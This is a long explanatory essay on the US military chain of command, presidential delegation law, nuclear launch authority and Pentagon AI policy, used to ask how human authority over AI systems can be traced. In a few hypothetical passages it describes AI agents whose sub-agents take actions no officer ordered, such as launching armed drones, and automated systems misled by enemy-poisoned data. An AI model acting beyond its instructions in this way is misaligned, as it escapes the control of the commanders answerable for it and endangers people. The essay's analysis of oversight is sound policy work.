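# The US military chain of command as a model for tracing human authority over AI systems

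## How operational command passes from the president to forces in the field

The chain of command of the United States armed forces is the line of people through whom authority passes from the president to units in the field, and who answer upward for what those units do. For military operations, it runs from the president to the Secretary of Defense, and then to the four-star general or admiral who heads a combatant command. A combatant command is a joint headquarters, such as Central Command, that runs operations in one region or function. Below its commander there are more levels, as authority passes through subordinate headquarters to a ship, a squadron or a platoon.

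The armed forces now use AI software at several points in the lower part of this chain of command. Some of it can choose its own steps towards a goal and delegate work to other software, so several layers may separate the person who gave the order from the system that acts on it. People who worry about this often cite the chain as an existing safeguard or as a model to copy. Whether they are right depends first on how the chain works among people under statute, presidential planning and military doctrine.

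### The chain in law

The Constitution makes the president Commander in Chief of the Army and Navy. It also gives Congress the power to declare war, to raise armies and to make rules for governing the forces. Congress has used its authority to set the chain of command by law, as the Congressional Research Service notes in its *Defense Primer* (2026). The rules are in chapter 6 of Title 10 of the United States Code, *Combatant Commands* (2024).

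Under section 162, command runs from the president to the Secretary of Defense, and from the Secretary to the commander of the combatant command, unless the president directs otherwise. (A September 2025 executive order made Secretary of War a secondary title for the Secretary of Defense.) Congress left the chain within each combatant command to its commander, a four-star officer, who prescribes it under section 164.

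The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, is outside the chain of command. Under section 163, the president may send communications to the combatant commanders through the Chairman, and the Secretary may assign the Chairman to oversee the commands' activities, but such an assignment "does not confer any command authority". An order that reaches Central Command from the Chairman's office is therefore the president's or the Secretary's order. The arrangement shows that a person can relay an order, and even oversee how others carry it out, without having any authority to give it.

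Under Section 164, a combatant commander answers to the president and the Secretary for performing the command's missions, and directly to the Secretary for its preparedness. The commander may give authoritative direction over all aspects of military operations, joint training and logistics, organise and employ the forces as the commander thinks necessary, and assign command functions to subordinates. Under the later subsections, printed in full in the United States Code's *Combatant Commands* (2018), subordinate commanders are responsible to the combatant commander on every matter within the commander's authority. An officer can normally take a post directly below the combatant commander only with that commander's agreement. The combatant commander then evaluates the officer and can suspend the officer from duty.

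A combatant commander who believes they lack enough authority over any part of their force to command it effectively must also promptly tell the Secretary of Defense. The drafters evidently foresaw that a commander might be formally responsible for a force without having the means to carry out that responsibility.

### The branch that fights and the branch that supplies

A second line, easily confused with the first, applies to forces that the Secretary of Defense has not assigned to a combatant command. It runs from the president to the Secretary of Defense and then to the Secretary of the Army, Navy or Air Force. The Army, Navy and Air Force departments recruit, train and equip people, and then provide them to the combatant commands. The uniformed service chiefs assist the civilian secretaries but do not direct campaigns.

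The two branches meet in service component commands. US Naval Forces Central Command, for example, belongs to the Navy and is subordinate to Central Command. The Navy pays, trains and promotes the component's sailors, and Central Command's combatant commander sends them on operations. Most money passes through the service branch, and the Congressional Research Service found no public way for Congress to directly track what each combatant command spends.

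Authority in both branches belongs to an office, not to a particular person. In September 2026 the Army and the Navy each had an acting secretary, and the Army's vice chief of staff was performing the duties of its chief. Tracing a decision to a human therefore requires knowing which office had the authority and who was filling that office when the decision was made.

### Why Congress clarified the chain in 1986

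The two branches were not always clearly separated. After the Second World War, President Truman and others wanted the services to work together more closely, while critics feared that merging them would create a military too strong for civilians to control. The compromise was the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a body of service chiefs meant to advise the president but not to command. The chiefs nonetheless had executive and administrative responsibilities for the combatant commands, which let them influence ongoing operations. This left some ambiguity about who was in charge until 1986.

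Failures in the field made the ambiguity hard to defend. Operation Eagle Claw, the April 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, combined aircraft and troops from several services that had trained largely apart. It ended at a desert landing site, where a helicopter struck a transport plane and eight servicemen died. In October 1983 a truck bomb killed 241 American servicemen at the Marine barracks in Beirut. Orders to the Marine unit there had to pass through several headquarters in Europe and the Mediterranean, and the official commission under Admiral Robert Long faulted the commanders along that chain for failing to supervise the unit's security. Two days after the bombing, American forces invaded Grenada, where Army and Navy units had trouble communicating with each other by radio.

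Congress responded with the Goldwater-Nichols Department of Defense Reorganization Act of 1986, the source of sections 161 to 164. The act made the combatant commander the one officer responsible for an operation in his or her area, whichever service the troops belong to. Beirut is the most instructive of the three cases for tracing authority through many layers, because everyone there had a superior and the chain was complete on paper.

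### The statute, the plan and the order

The statute establishes who answers to whom. Other documents specify which commander is responsible for the Red Sea and whether anyone may fire a missile there.

The Unified Command Plan is the president's document that sets up the combatant commands and assigns their missions and areas. Its legal basis is section 161, under which the president, acting through the Secretary and with the Chairman's advice, establishes the commands and prescribes their force structure. The Chairman must review missions and boundaries at least every two years and recommend changes. The Congressional Research Service describes the plan as classified, while other accounts describe it as only restricted. Either way, the public cannot read the full text. Outsiders follow the plan mainly through boundary announcements and the short memoranda in which presidents approve revisions,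 as they did in 2011, 2019 and 2023. The department moved Israel into Central Command's area in 2021 and Greenland into Northern Command's in June 2025. Each change made a different officer responsible for the place without altering the statutory chain.

The founding of Space Command shows how the plan and the statute work together. In December 2018 President Trump, citing section 161, signed a memorandum to the Secretary of Defense that ordered the command established and gave it the space duties Strategic Command had held. He left the full list of its authorities to the next update of the plan.

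A commander needs an order to use force in a particular case, because neither the chain nor the plan authorises it. The president, or the Secretary on the president's authority, starts a specific operation by issuing an execute order. Rules of engagement state when forces may open fire and the limits on how they do it. A commander further down can usually tighten these rules but needs permission from above to loosen them. An execute order may cover a single raid, while standing rules of engagement also apply to routine work such as sentry duty.

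Anyone trying to find out who allowed a strike will therefore learn little from the Unified Command Plan and much more from the execute order and the messages around it. Members of the Senate Armed Services Committee appear to agree. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the committee's version of the annual defence bill, includes a section that would require the Pentagon to keep all its records of the American strikes on vessels in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. These include execute orders, legal opinions, strike videos, aircrew debriefings and the chat logs from just before, during and after each strike. The chat logs add to the formal record of what a superior permitted because they are closer to what the people involved knew at the time.

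### Three grades of authority

US joint doctrine, the written guidance common to all the services, divides command into grades, and a commander can delegate a lower grade while keeping the higher one.

Combatant command authority is the full set of powers in section 164, and only the combatant commander holds it. The commander cannot delegate it, but can delegate operational control, which is the authority to organise and employ forces, set objectives and assign tasks. Whoever receives operational control may in turn give subordinates tactical control, which covers only directing movements and actions for a particular task.

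| Grade | What the holder may do | What the holder lacks | Can the holder delegate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combatant command authority | Everything in section 164, including direction of logistics and joint training | Powers that remain with the military departments, such as recruiting | No |
| Operational control | Organise and employ forces, set objectives, assign tasks | General authority over logistics, administration, discipline, internal organisation and unit training | Yes, within the command |
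| Tactical control | Direct movements and the use of force for a given task | Authority to reorganise the force or give it a different mission | Yes, to lower levels |

Suppose the Secretary assigns a destroyer to Central Command. The four-star commander has combatant command authority over it and gives operational control to the admiral who leads the naval component. That admiral forms a task force to escort merchant ships and gives its commander tactical control of the destroyer during the escort. The task force commander can tell the ship where to steam and which approaching boats to engage, within the rules of engagement. He cannot transfer it to another task force, and he has no authority over its crew's training or its next refit.

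At each step down the chain, commanders can still send people into danger but have less authority over what makes the unit fit for it. This works for ships and battalions because someone higher up still looks after training and repair. But the officer closest to the action may know least about how a piece of equipment was built or tested.

Authority narrows as it passes down the chain, but the commanders who delegate it remain responsible. When the admiral hands over tactical control, she still answers for the escort, and the combatant commander still answers to the Secretary and the president for the mission. Delegation in this sense means giving another party limited authority to act on one's behalf while remaining responsible. How far the president can delegate is a separate legal question.

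### A change in progress: the Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon is now trying to add a combatant command for drones and robots, and the attempt shows which parts of the structure are easy to change.

The first and easiest step came in April 2026, when General Francis Donovan, the Marine who leads Southern Command, directed the creation of his own autonomous warfare command, according to Air University's *Southcom Establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). He could do this because section 164 gives combatant commanders broad power to organise their assigned forces. Hegseth's own plan that month was also modest, a joint headquarters one level below the combatant commands, as Novelly reported in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (2026).

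The plan had grown by 30 September, when Hegseth used a speech at Quantico, Virginia, to announce an Autonomous Warfare Command that would rank alongside Central Command and the other combatant commands. It would be the twelfth, according to Peniston's *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (2026). The target date is 1 October 2027. Until then, a team called Project Agincourt is to prepare for the new command. Its leaders are Owen West, on leave from running the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL.

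Unlike Space Command, the proposed command would have "service-like authorities", a phrase that Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, took from the announcement. These are powers that normally belong to the branch that supplies the forces, such as buying equipment and shaping careers. Hegseth said that the aim was to "fuse procurement with operations at scale". Special Operations Command and Cyber Command are precedents for giving a command unusual legal powers, but Congress granted theirs by statute. Each service is also to set up a component command for the new headquarters, as Myers and Tucker reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

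West and Strasiser set the timetable in a one-page memo of 30 November, which Vincent (2026) obtained for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. They promised to confer with Congress about the acquisition and service-like authorities by the end of December and to give the president the Pentagon's choice of commander by 7 January 2027. They also wrote that the command's mission had been officially approved. The mission, as they describe it, is largely to build and sustain unmanned systems at low cost.

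Section 161 seems to let the president establish a unified combatant command without new legislation, although Vincent writes that one requires statutory authorisation. Outside times of hostilities, the president must notify and brief Congress within 60 days afterwards. Space Command, for example, began with a presidential memorandum. But a new command still needs Congress for money and for any powers that existing law does not provide, and a four-star commander needs the Senate's consent. Defense One's *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (2026) traced the autonomous command's start-up funds to a budget bill whose passage was in doubt. Cancian (2026), in *Reshaping Defense*, expected a long process for all the initiatives that Hegseth had announced.

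If Congress does not act, West and Strasiser wrote in the memo, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". "Available" limits this to authority he already has, which he can delegate to a new headquarters, for example by assigning forces to it or letting its commander sign contracts on his behalf. He cannot delegate a power that Congress has given to nobody, or has given to someone else and barred him from moving. The statement comes from two project managers and is neither a legal opinion nor Hegseth's own account of his powers.

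Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's bill provides that the president "may" establish a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, and the committee's summary also describes the provision as permitting it. For six existing regional commands, from Africa to the Indo-Pacific, the bill uses "shall" instead, which would fix in statute a matter that presidents have handled through the Unified Command Plan. Responsible Statecraft reported that the Pentagon had been weighing a cut from eleven commands to eight at the time.

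Under the bill, the head of the new robotics command could not exercise operational control over forces in another combatant commander's area unless that commander transferred control or the Secretary specifically ordered it. The robotics command would fund detachments in each region, but they would work under the regional commander's operational control. The Secretary could delegate contracting authority to the head of the robotics command, with a limit of $20 million on each contract for experimental and early equipment. The command would not be responsible for nuclear command systems or autonomous cyber capabilities.

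The Air & Space Forces Association, in its *Letter on Robotic and Autonomous Command NDAA Provision* (2026), nevertheless told the committee's leaders that a separate command would slow these systems down and complicate their use. It quoted the retired general David Deptula, who warned of "a new seam in command and control" between the drones and the commanders responsible for the outcome of the fight. The warning is partly unfair to section 917, because an order to strike would still normally come through the regional commander. It is stronger on funding and testing, because the regional commander would be using systems that another four-star officer had paid for and, for many programmes, had personally certified as effective. If one of them hit the wrong target, operational control would trace to the regional commander, even though the explanation might lie with the officer who certified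 the system.

### Human control and the layers below a commander

All the authority described so far passes between people. When a machine is involved, many governments and campaigners apply the standard of meaningful human control, which requires people to have enough knowledge, time and power to shape what a system does and to answer for it. The British organisation Article 36 brought the phrase into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013, and no treaty yet defines it.

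An officer can meet some parts of the standard without meeting others. One who approves a target with good intelligence but only ten seconds to look at it has knowledge but not enough time. If a drone goes astray after its radio link fails, the officer watching it may have both knowledge and time but has no power over it. The chain of command is strongest on the last requirement, responsibility, because some commander above must always answer for what happens. A commander can therefore be fully responsible for a strike that nobody had time to consider.

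The difficulty of meeting the standard depends on where in the chain of command the AI is used. When the War Department announced its AI Acceleration Strategy, it listed projects as different as AI-powered swarms, "battle management agents" and GenAI.mil, a platform that gives staff access to generative AI models. At the highest level, decision-support software sorts intelligence or ranks possible targets for commanders and their staff. A person reads the result and gives the order. Lower down, an operator may use AI as a tool. For example, a drone pilot picks out a vehicle and the software keeps the camera or the weapon on it. Here too a person has chosen the particular act, though perhaps not every detail of how the machine carries it out.

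An AI agent receives a goal and takes actions towards it, so the person who set the goal may not have foreseen any particular action. The agent may also split the work among sub-agents, which are other AI systems that it starts and instructs. A sub-agent may have a task that no officer specified, and the officer whose order began the process may not know that the sub-agent exists.

Section 164 gives a commander several means of controlling subordinates, including a say in their appointment, written evaluations, suspension and, as a last resort, court-martial. All of these can be applied only to people. When AI supports a decision or serves as a tool, a person subject to these measures is working directly with it, but when a sub-agent acts, the nearest such person may be two or three layers above it.

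## What a president may lawfully delegate, and to whom

No president could personally make every decision that the law assigns to the office. Congress and the courts accepted this long ago and developed rules that deal mainly with who may receive an authority and who is responsible for its use. These rules show what the law requires of a delegate clearly enough to test whether a machine could be one, even though they weren't written with software in mind.

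### The statute on presidential delegation

The general delegation statute, section 301 of Title 3 of the United States Code, dates from 1950. It lets the president delegate any function that a law gives to the president, and the recipient can then perform it without further approval. The recipient must be the head of an executive department or agency, or an official there whose appointment requires the Senate's consent. The president must put the delegation in writing and publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and can attach conditions or revoke it at any time. The president remains responsible for what the recipient does, much as the admiral who hands over tactical control of a destroyer remains responsible for the escort.

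Some functions stay with the president regardless. Section 302 excludes any that Congress has barred the president from delegating, and occasionally a court has found that a function calls for the president's own judgement. In 1887 the Supreme Court considered the case of Benjamin Runkle, an Army major whom a court-martial had sentenced to dismissal. The law required the president to confirm the sentence. The War Department's order did not show that the president had looked at the case himself, so the Court held the dismissal invalid. Confirming a sentence was a judicial act, in its view, and the president could not leave it to somebody else. (Later decisions were readier to presume that the president had done the deciding.)

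It is hard to say which decisions about war resemble Runkle's case. In 2002 Congress authorised the president to use the armed forces against Iraq "as he determines to be necessary and appropriate" (quoted in *Delegating War Powers*, 2024). Nobody thought this required him to choose each target. Congress more plausibly meant him to decide personally whether force was necessary at all.

Under an older rule from the law of agency, someone who receives a specific power because of particular qualities cannot pass it to a third party unless the original holder permits it. The Federalist Society explains this rule in arguing that Congress should be held to it too. The military grades of authority fit this pattern, since a commander may pass on only those that doctrine allows.

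Under section 301, a president cannot delegate a function to a machine, because a machine does not head a department and the Senate cannot confirm it. But a president who wanted software to make a decision would hardly need to name it in the Federal Register. The president could delegate the function to the Secretary of Defense, whose staff could then build a system to perform it. The law on subdelegation, the passing on of delegated authority, therefore matters more here than section 301 does.

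### Officers, outsiders and software

The leading modern case is *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC*, which the federal appeals court in Washington decided in 2004. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission to decide which parts of their networks the established telephone companies must lease to competitors. The commission left some of those decisions to state regulators, and the court ruled that it could not. When Congress gives authority to a federal officer or agency, courts presume that a subordinate officer may receive it, unless there is evidence that Congress wanted otherwise. Outsiders, however, may receive it only if Congress has affirmatively allowed it. The court treated state regulators as outsiders, even though they were public bodies that knew the industry well.

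The court reasoned that an agency clearly remains responsible for what its own subordinates do, but the public may not know whom to blame when an outsider decides. Outsiders may also lack the agency's national perspective. They can still gather facts and give advice, but the agency must make the decision itself rather than rubber-stamp their recommendations. A vague claim to have the final say does not make an arrangement lawful if someone else actually decides.

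Software could arguably be treated as either a subordinate or an outsider. It is like a subordinate in that the department controls its use and can restrict it or switch it off, and no other public body shares the blame for what it does. Like an outsider, though, it holds no office and has sworn no oath. A private company may also have trained it, in which case its behaviour in an unforeseen situation would depend as much on that company's training as on any order.

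A third answer, that the presumption does not apply to software, seems better than either. The presumption distinguishes among parties that can hold authority, and the law has so far treated computers as equipment. The Constitution's Appointments Clause supports this answer, since the Supreme Court has read it to require a proper appointment for anyone who exercises significant federal authority in a continuing post. But if software is equipment, the officer who uses it must make the decision, and the objection to rubber-stamping then applies to the officer. A targeting cell that approves every name on a computer's list would have the same defect as an agency that signs whatever its consultants draft, because no one with lawful authority would really have made the decision.

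### Why command may escape these rules

All of this is administrative law and may not apply to military command. *U.S. Telecom* concerned a job Congress gave to a regulator, but the president's command of the armed forces comes from the Constitution. Section 302 also does not limit any inherent right the president may have to delegate. The Administrative Procedure Act, under which people usually challenge agency decisions in court, exempts military authority exercised in the field in time of war. The Supreme Court has also held that the president is not an "agency" under that act.

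Judges and scholars who want stricter limits on delegation mostly exempt national security, as Knowles (2021) found in *Delegating National Security*. Knowles argued that this exemption defeats the purposes of limiting delegation, which are to protect the separation of powers and individual liberty.

Military practice also fits the insider–outsider distinction poorly. Presidents have put American troops under the operational control of foreign officers, who are outsiders by any definition. When Congress considered restricting this for United Nations missions, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel said in 1996 that the Constitution lets only the president choose "the particular personnel" who exercise tactical and operational control. Prakash's *Deciphering the Commander-in-Chief Clause* cites the opinion as one of many overreaching claims. Even if the opinion is right, it concerns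 a choice among people and does not address AI systems.

One limit seems to come from the Constitution itself. The legal scholars David Barron and Martin Lederman argue that the framers made the president Commander in Chief so that one officer "and no other" would be ultimately responsible, and that Congress may not give ultimate command to anybody else. In 1867, for example, Congress required all of President Andrew Johnson's orders to the Army to go through General Ulysses Grant and barred Johnson from removing Grant without the Senate's approval. Ramsey and Vladeck, in *Commander in Chief Clause*, think this was probably unconstitutional.

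Barron and Lederman's argument limits what Congress may do, but it can reasonably be extended to the president, though they were not writing about machines. If the clause exists to keep one elected person answerable for the use of the armed forces, a president who let software decide whether to attack another country would defeat that purpose just as Congress did in 1867. The extended argument would protect only ultimate command, so it would not prevent a task force commander from letting software steer a drone.

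Prakash reads the clause much more narrowly. In the eighteenth century Britain had hundreds of commanders in chief, one for each unit of any size, and nearly all of them took orders from someone else. Alexander Hamilton called the American president the "first General and Admiral", and Prakash compares the position to an editor in chief's. Prakash argues that the title gives the president no exclusive power over operations, because legislatures had always directed such commanders, often intrusively. On this reading Congress could forbid any delegation to a machine, or name the officer who must make a given decision. John Yoo, the best-known defender of the opposite view, holds that Congress infringes the clause when it tries to control the military against the president's wishes.

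Ramsey, writing separately from Vladeck, takes a middle position that is more useful for AI. He argues that Congress can make general rules for the armed forces but cannot direct a battle. His example is the retreat from New York in 1776, when Congress told George Washington not to damage the city. He argues that such an order would be invalid under the present Constitution, but a general law on the treatment of civilian property would be valid. A standing ban on letting software launch certain weapons looks like a general law, while a vote against using a particular drone system in next week's raid looks more like the order to Washington.

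### Deeks on the cost of delegating force

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, has done the most to connect this law with autonomous systems. *(Sub)Delegating National Security Powers* (Deeks, 2024) examines how presidents delegate their powers to use force. Presidents face pressure to delegate partly because a commander near the fighting may have only minutes to act, and Deeks expects "hyperwar", combat too fast for people to follow, to increase that pressure. Deeks told UVA Law in *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor* that recent presidents have let the military launch offensive cyber operations without presidential approval.

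Deeks also identifies several drawbacks to delegation. The recipient may not do what the president intended. More junior officials usually have a narrower view of foreign policy, so a fleet commander may take an action that seems sensible but wrecks a negotiation he doesn't know about. Delegating authority below the Secretary of Defense also shifts control of war from civilians to military officers, who come next in the chain of command. Voters also find it harder to hold anyone to account. Deeks said in the interview that a delegation can obscure who actually made a particular decision, which also makes authority harder to trace.

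Many of these delegations are classified, which makes the problem worse. Deeks found that Congress, and sometimes even the president, does not know about all the delegations in force. Deeks wants them disclosed and organised more consistently. Presidents have resisted even modest statutory limits, so the proposal depends heavily on their cooperation.

A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI describes AI as a possible "cognitive proxy" that would carry the president's preferences into decisions throughout the executive branch. If it worked, it might follow the president's intent more closely than a general would. The commentary also warns that opaque systems acting in milliseconds inside secret programmes would be impossible to oversee. AI could then strengthen the president's control over the government while making it harder for anyone else to check the president.

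### Automated responses and the start of a war

Deeks's second paper of 2024, *Delegating War Initiation to Machines*, applies the argument to self-defence. Suppose a state lets its nuclear command system determine on its own when an attack is imminent and launch in response. Or suppose its cyber defences respond to an intrusion at a military base by triggering implants that were planted earlier in the attacker's networks and cause physical damage. Domestic law normally reserves the decision to start a war to particular people. Deeks argues that if the automatic response starts a war, installing the system may "effectively" have delegated that decision to a machine. A government should therefore check its law on delegating force before building such a system.

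An obvious reply is that nobody has delegated anything, because the president decided in advance that the forces should do B if A happened, and the computer only detected A. Navies have worked this way for decades. The Phalanx gun on American warships can fire automatically at an incoming missile, and few people would call the gun the captain's delegate.

The reply works when A is something an instrument can measure, such as a fast object closing on the ship. It works much less well when A is "an imminent attack", because somebody has to judge whether the signs amount to one. If the software makes that judgment, the president has decided how to respond but has left the software to decide the most important question, whether an attack is imminent. Both of Deeks's examples are closer to this second kind. The cyber example also goes beyond stopping the intrusion to wrecking equipment in the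 attacker's country. James Madison told the Constitutional Convention that the president would keep the power to repel sudden attacks, but it is at least arguable whether doing so counts as repelling one.

Deeks returned to the subject in a policy brief for the Australian government, collected in Erskine (2025), *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*. The brief lists ways an automated decision to use force could go wrong: poor training, data poisoned by an enemy, or two states' systems interacting in a way neither side intended. A state that used force because of such an error would probably have broken international law unless the mistake was honest and objectively reasonable, or the state had some other recognised excuse. Deeks wants senior leaders to say clearly whether domestic law allows them to delegate the use of force to autonomous systems, and by what standards.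 Deeks also argues that states should hesitate to replace people with machines that are no more accurate, since an adversary may forgive a human error more readily than a mechanical one.

### Eisenhower's advance authority to use nuclear weapons

The United States has already authorised human commanders to start a nuclear exchange before it knew the circumstances in which they might do so. President Eisenhower approved the basic authorisation in May 1957, and the Pentagon sent detailed instructions to commanders in 1959. By Deeks's count, seven military officials held the authority, including the heads of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic.

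On paper, a commander could respond to an attack on the United States or on major American forces abroad only if there was no time to get a decision from the president or a lawful successor. He had to guard against acting on an accident or bad information, and his authority lasted only until he could reach someone entitled to decide.

In practice, control was looser. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command in the Pacific for the Pentagon, later wrote that the commander there, Admiral Harry Felt, had passed similar authority to his own subordinates. Ellsberg also reported that communications between Washington and Hawaii failed for part of most days, so a condition meant for a catastrophe was often partly met in routine operations. Many weapons had no coded locks, so a commander's discipline was the main safeguard against unauthorised use. Kennedy ordered locks for weapons in Europe only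 in 1962.

Within days of the inauguration, Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him that a subordinate who could not reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Kennedy nevertheless left the delegation instructions in force, and Johnson renewed them in 1964. The public did not see them for about forty years.

This history illustrates Deeks's worry about control of war passing from civilians to officers. It also suggests that section 301 does little to constrain command. The written instructions went to senior officers whose appointments needed the Senate's consent, but nobody published them in the Federal Register. The White House evidently regarded this as a matter of military command.

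This delegation is a weaker precedent for machines than it first appears, because each of the seven still had to judge whether the attack was real and whether the president was truly out of reach, and any of them could have waited. In November 1979, a training scenario on a computer at the North American air defence headquarters appeared to show a massive Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no sign of an attack, and stood down. Software with permission to act on that display would have needed an equally good way to check the warning.

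### Which rule now requires a human in nuclear decisions

Until recently, the clearest rule was in the Biden administration's 2024 framework for AI in national security, which barred agencies from using AI to remove a human from actions critical to the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The framework rested on a presidential memorandum that the Trump administration rescinded in June 2026, so the rule is no longer safe to rely on.

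Congress has enacted a weaker provision in the annual defence authorisation act for 2025. The U.S. Congress's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* states a policy that the use of AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including the principle of requiring "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" to use nuclear weapons. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* describes this as ensuring that final authorisation remains under human control. That reading is generous, and Encode is an advocacy group that helped develop the provision. "Should not" creates no prohibition, and the section sets no penalty or procedure. The human actions it mentions also come after the president has decided, so a missile crew turning its keys would satisfy the principle even if software had produced the warning, the list of options and the recommendation.

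The following year's act does not appear to have strengthened this. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* reviews the act's nuclear provisions and lists none on AI in launch decisions.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027, which also contains the plan for a robotics command, would prohibit the use of autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). This would be a general rule of the kind that Ramsey thinks Congress may make. The House passed its own version of the bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). In October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong limits on military AI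 in the final act, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

Even if enacted, the measure would leave much unsettled. The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well, and a rule about the launch decision would not necessarily cover software that warns the president of an attack. Benjamin Zala, in another of the briefs that Erskine collected, treats early warning as a separate danger from automated launch and recommends limiting what governments use AI-assisted warnings for. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls human launch authority a broad political principle that states must still turn into operational safeguards.

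For now, the main protection is the long-standing practice that only the president orders nuclear use. As Rudesill describes in *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control*, the president can order an attack at any time without anyone else's agreement. He proposes a statute on the decision process, modelled on the laws for covert action and foreign surveillance, because a president can waive rules that the White House has set for itself. His concern is a reckless or hasty president, but the reasoning applies equally to a president who wants to hand the decision over, as Eisenhower did without asking Congress.

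## The view that the existing chain of command already covers AI

Most writers on military AI treat nuclear launch as a special case. For nearly everything else, the US government holds that the existing chain of command is enough, because software is equipment and its users already answer to superiors. A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that the people who operate an AI tool and their superiors, not "the software itself", must answer for whether its use is lawful.

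Commanders have long used weapons that act on their own after release. A homing torpedo, for example, detects a sound and steers toward it. The torpedo has no authority to exceed, so if it sinks the wrong ship, investigators ask what the captain knew about nearby shipping, who cleared the shot and whether the torpedo had a known fault.

The chain can also hold people responsible well above the point where the equipment failed. In August 2017 the destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The crew had lost track of which touch-screen console controlled the steering. The collision followed several other accidents in the region, and within days the Navy removed the three-star admiral who commanded the Seventh Fleet, although he had not been aboard. The ship's captain later pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty.

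A moral argument also supports keeping software out of the chain. If software could share responsibility, every officer above it would have an excuse. An officer who knows the software cannot be blamed has a strong reason to find out what it does before using it.

The chain of command governs soldiers as well as torpedoes, even though soldiers are harder to predict, but armed forces control the two by different means. Engineers test a torpedo until they know what it will do, and it can't take on a new task. A soldier can take on new tasks, but also understands orders and can face a court-martial for disobeying them. An AI agent may be able to do as wide a range of things as a soldier, but the threat of court-martial can't deter it. The view therefore depends heavily on whether testing and technical limits can control software as effectively as discipline controls soldiers.

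### A "succession of individuals"

The most authoritative statement of this view is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), or Memorandum 11, which President Trump issued on 5 June 2026. It attributes public trust in the armed forces to "an unbroken chain of command and accountability", which runs from the democratic process through civilian and military leaders "to the men and women who carry out the mission". The definitions at the end likewise treat a chain of command as made up of people, calling it "the properly designated succession of individuals" through which authority, direction and control pass in pursuit of a lawful objective.

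If only individuals can be links in the chain of command, an AI system cannot hold authority, and whatever it does is the act of the people using it. When an agent instructs a sub-agent, the instruction is not an order in the military sense, just as a thermostat's signal to a boiler is not an order. The chain ends at the last properly designated person, and everything below is that person's equipment, however many programs it includes.

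It also follows that software can never break the chain, because it was never part of it. The chain is then unbroken almost by definition, so learning that it is unbroken tells us little. Suppose a brigade commander tells an AI agent to keep a road clear for a week, and on the sixth day its sub-agents send out armed drones. The succession of individuals is intact, but whether the commander directed or controlled those flights is a separate question of fact.

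On a stricter reading, an arrangement in which software did the real directing would violate the memorandum, because direction and control must pass through individuals. This reading fits the wording better, but the memorandum provides no way to tell when software has begun to direct.

The memorandum requires national security agencies to assure that all the AI they adopt has two engineering properties, steerability and controllability. Steerability is the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues given objectives. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". The definitions don't specify who must have these abilities, so a system might meet them because engineers in Virginia could adjust it, even if the officer using it at sea could not. Corrective action may also come after the outcome,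 which is good enough when a supply program orders too many tyres but of little use once a missile has hit the wrong building.

Memorandum 11 orders the Secretary to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to ensure the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) likewise promises "clear lines of accountability". The word "respect" is unusual for equipment and suggests concern about software that might act outside its instructions, or perhaps about the companies behind it. The memorandum elsewhere restricts those companies' power to disable or alter military AI.

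The paragraph headed "Accountability" covers less than its title suggests. It bars the national security agencies from using AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and requires them to protect civil liberties and privacy. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for ensuring that "these obligations are met at every level of command", but the obligations listed there do not cover a strike on the wrong people.

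Defenders of Memorandum 11 can fairly answer that the law of war already binds commanders, and that the memorandum's paragraph on assurance requires AI to comply with applicable law. But then the memorandum adds little on targeting, and the claim that the existing chain of command is adequate depends on older rules. The most important of these is the directive that the president ordered the Pentagon to revise.

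### How Directive 3000.09 works

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the current public version of Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. It classifies weapons by whether the weapon itself or an operator, defined in the glossary as a person, selects the target. An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". It is also operator-supervised if an operator can stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, though it may find and track them itself and time the shot.

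Under the directive's central requirement, all these weapons must be designed to let the people who command and operate them exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" in using force. A Congressional Research Service primer, updated in March 2026, quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning varies with the weapon and the circumstances. According to the primer, human judgment means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control. A commander who sends a drone to attack missile boats in a defined stretch of sea for one hour might exercise enough judgment without ever seeing a boat.

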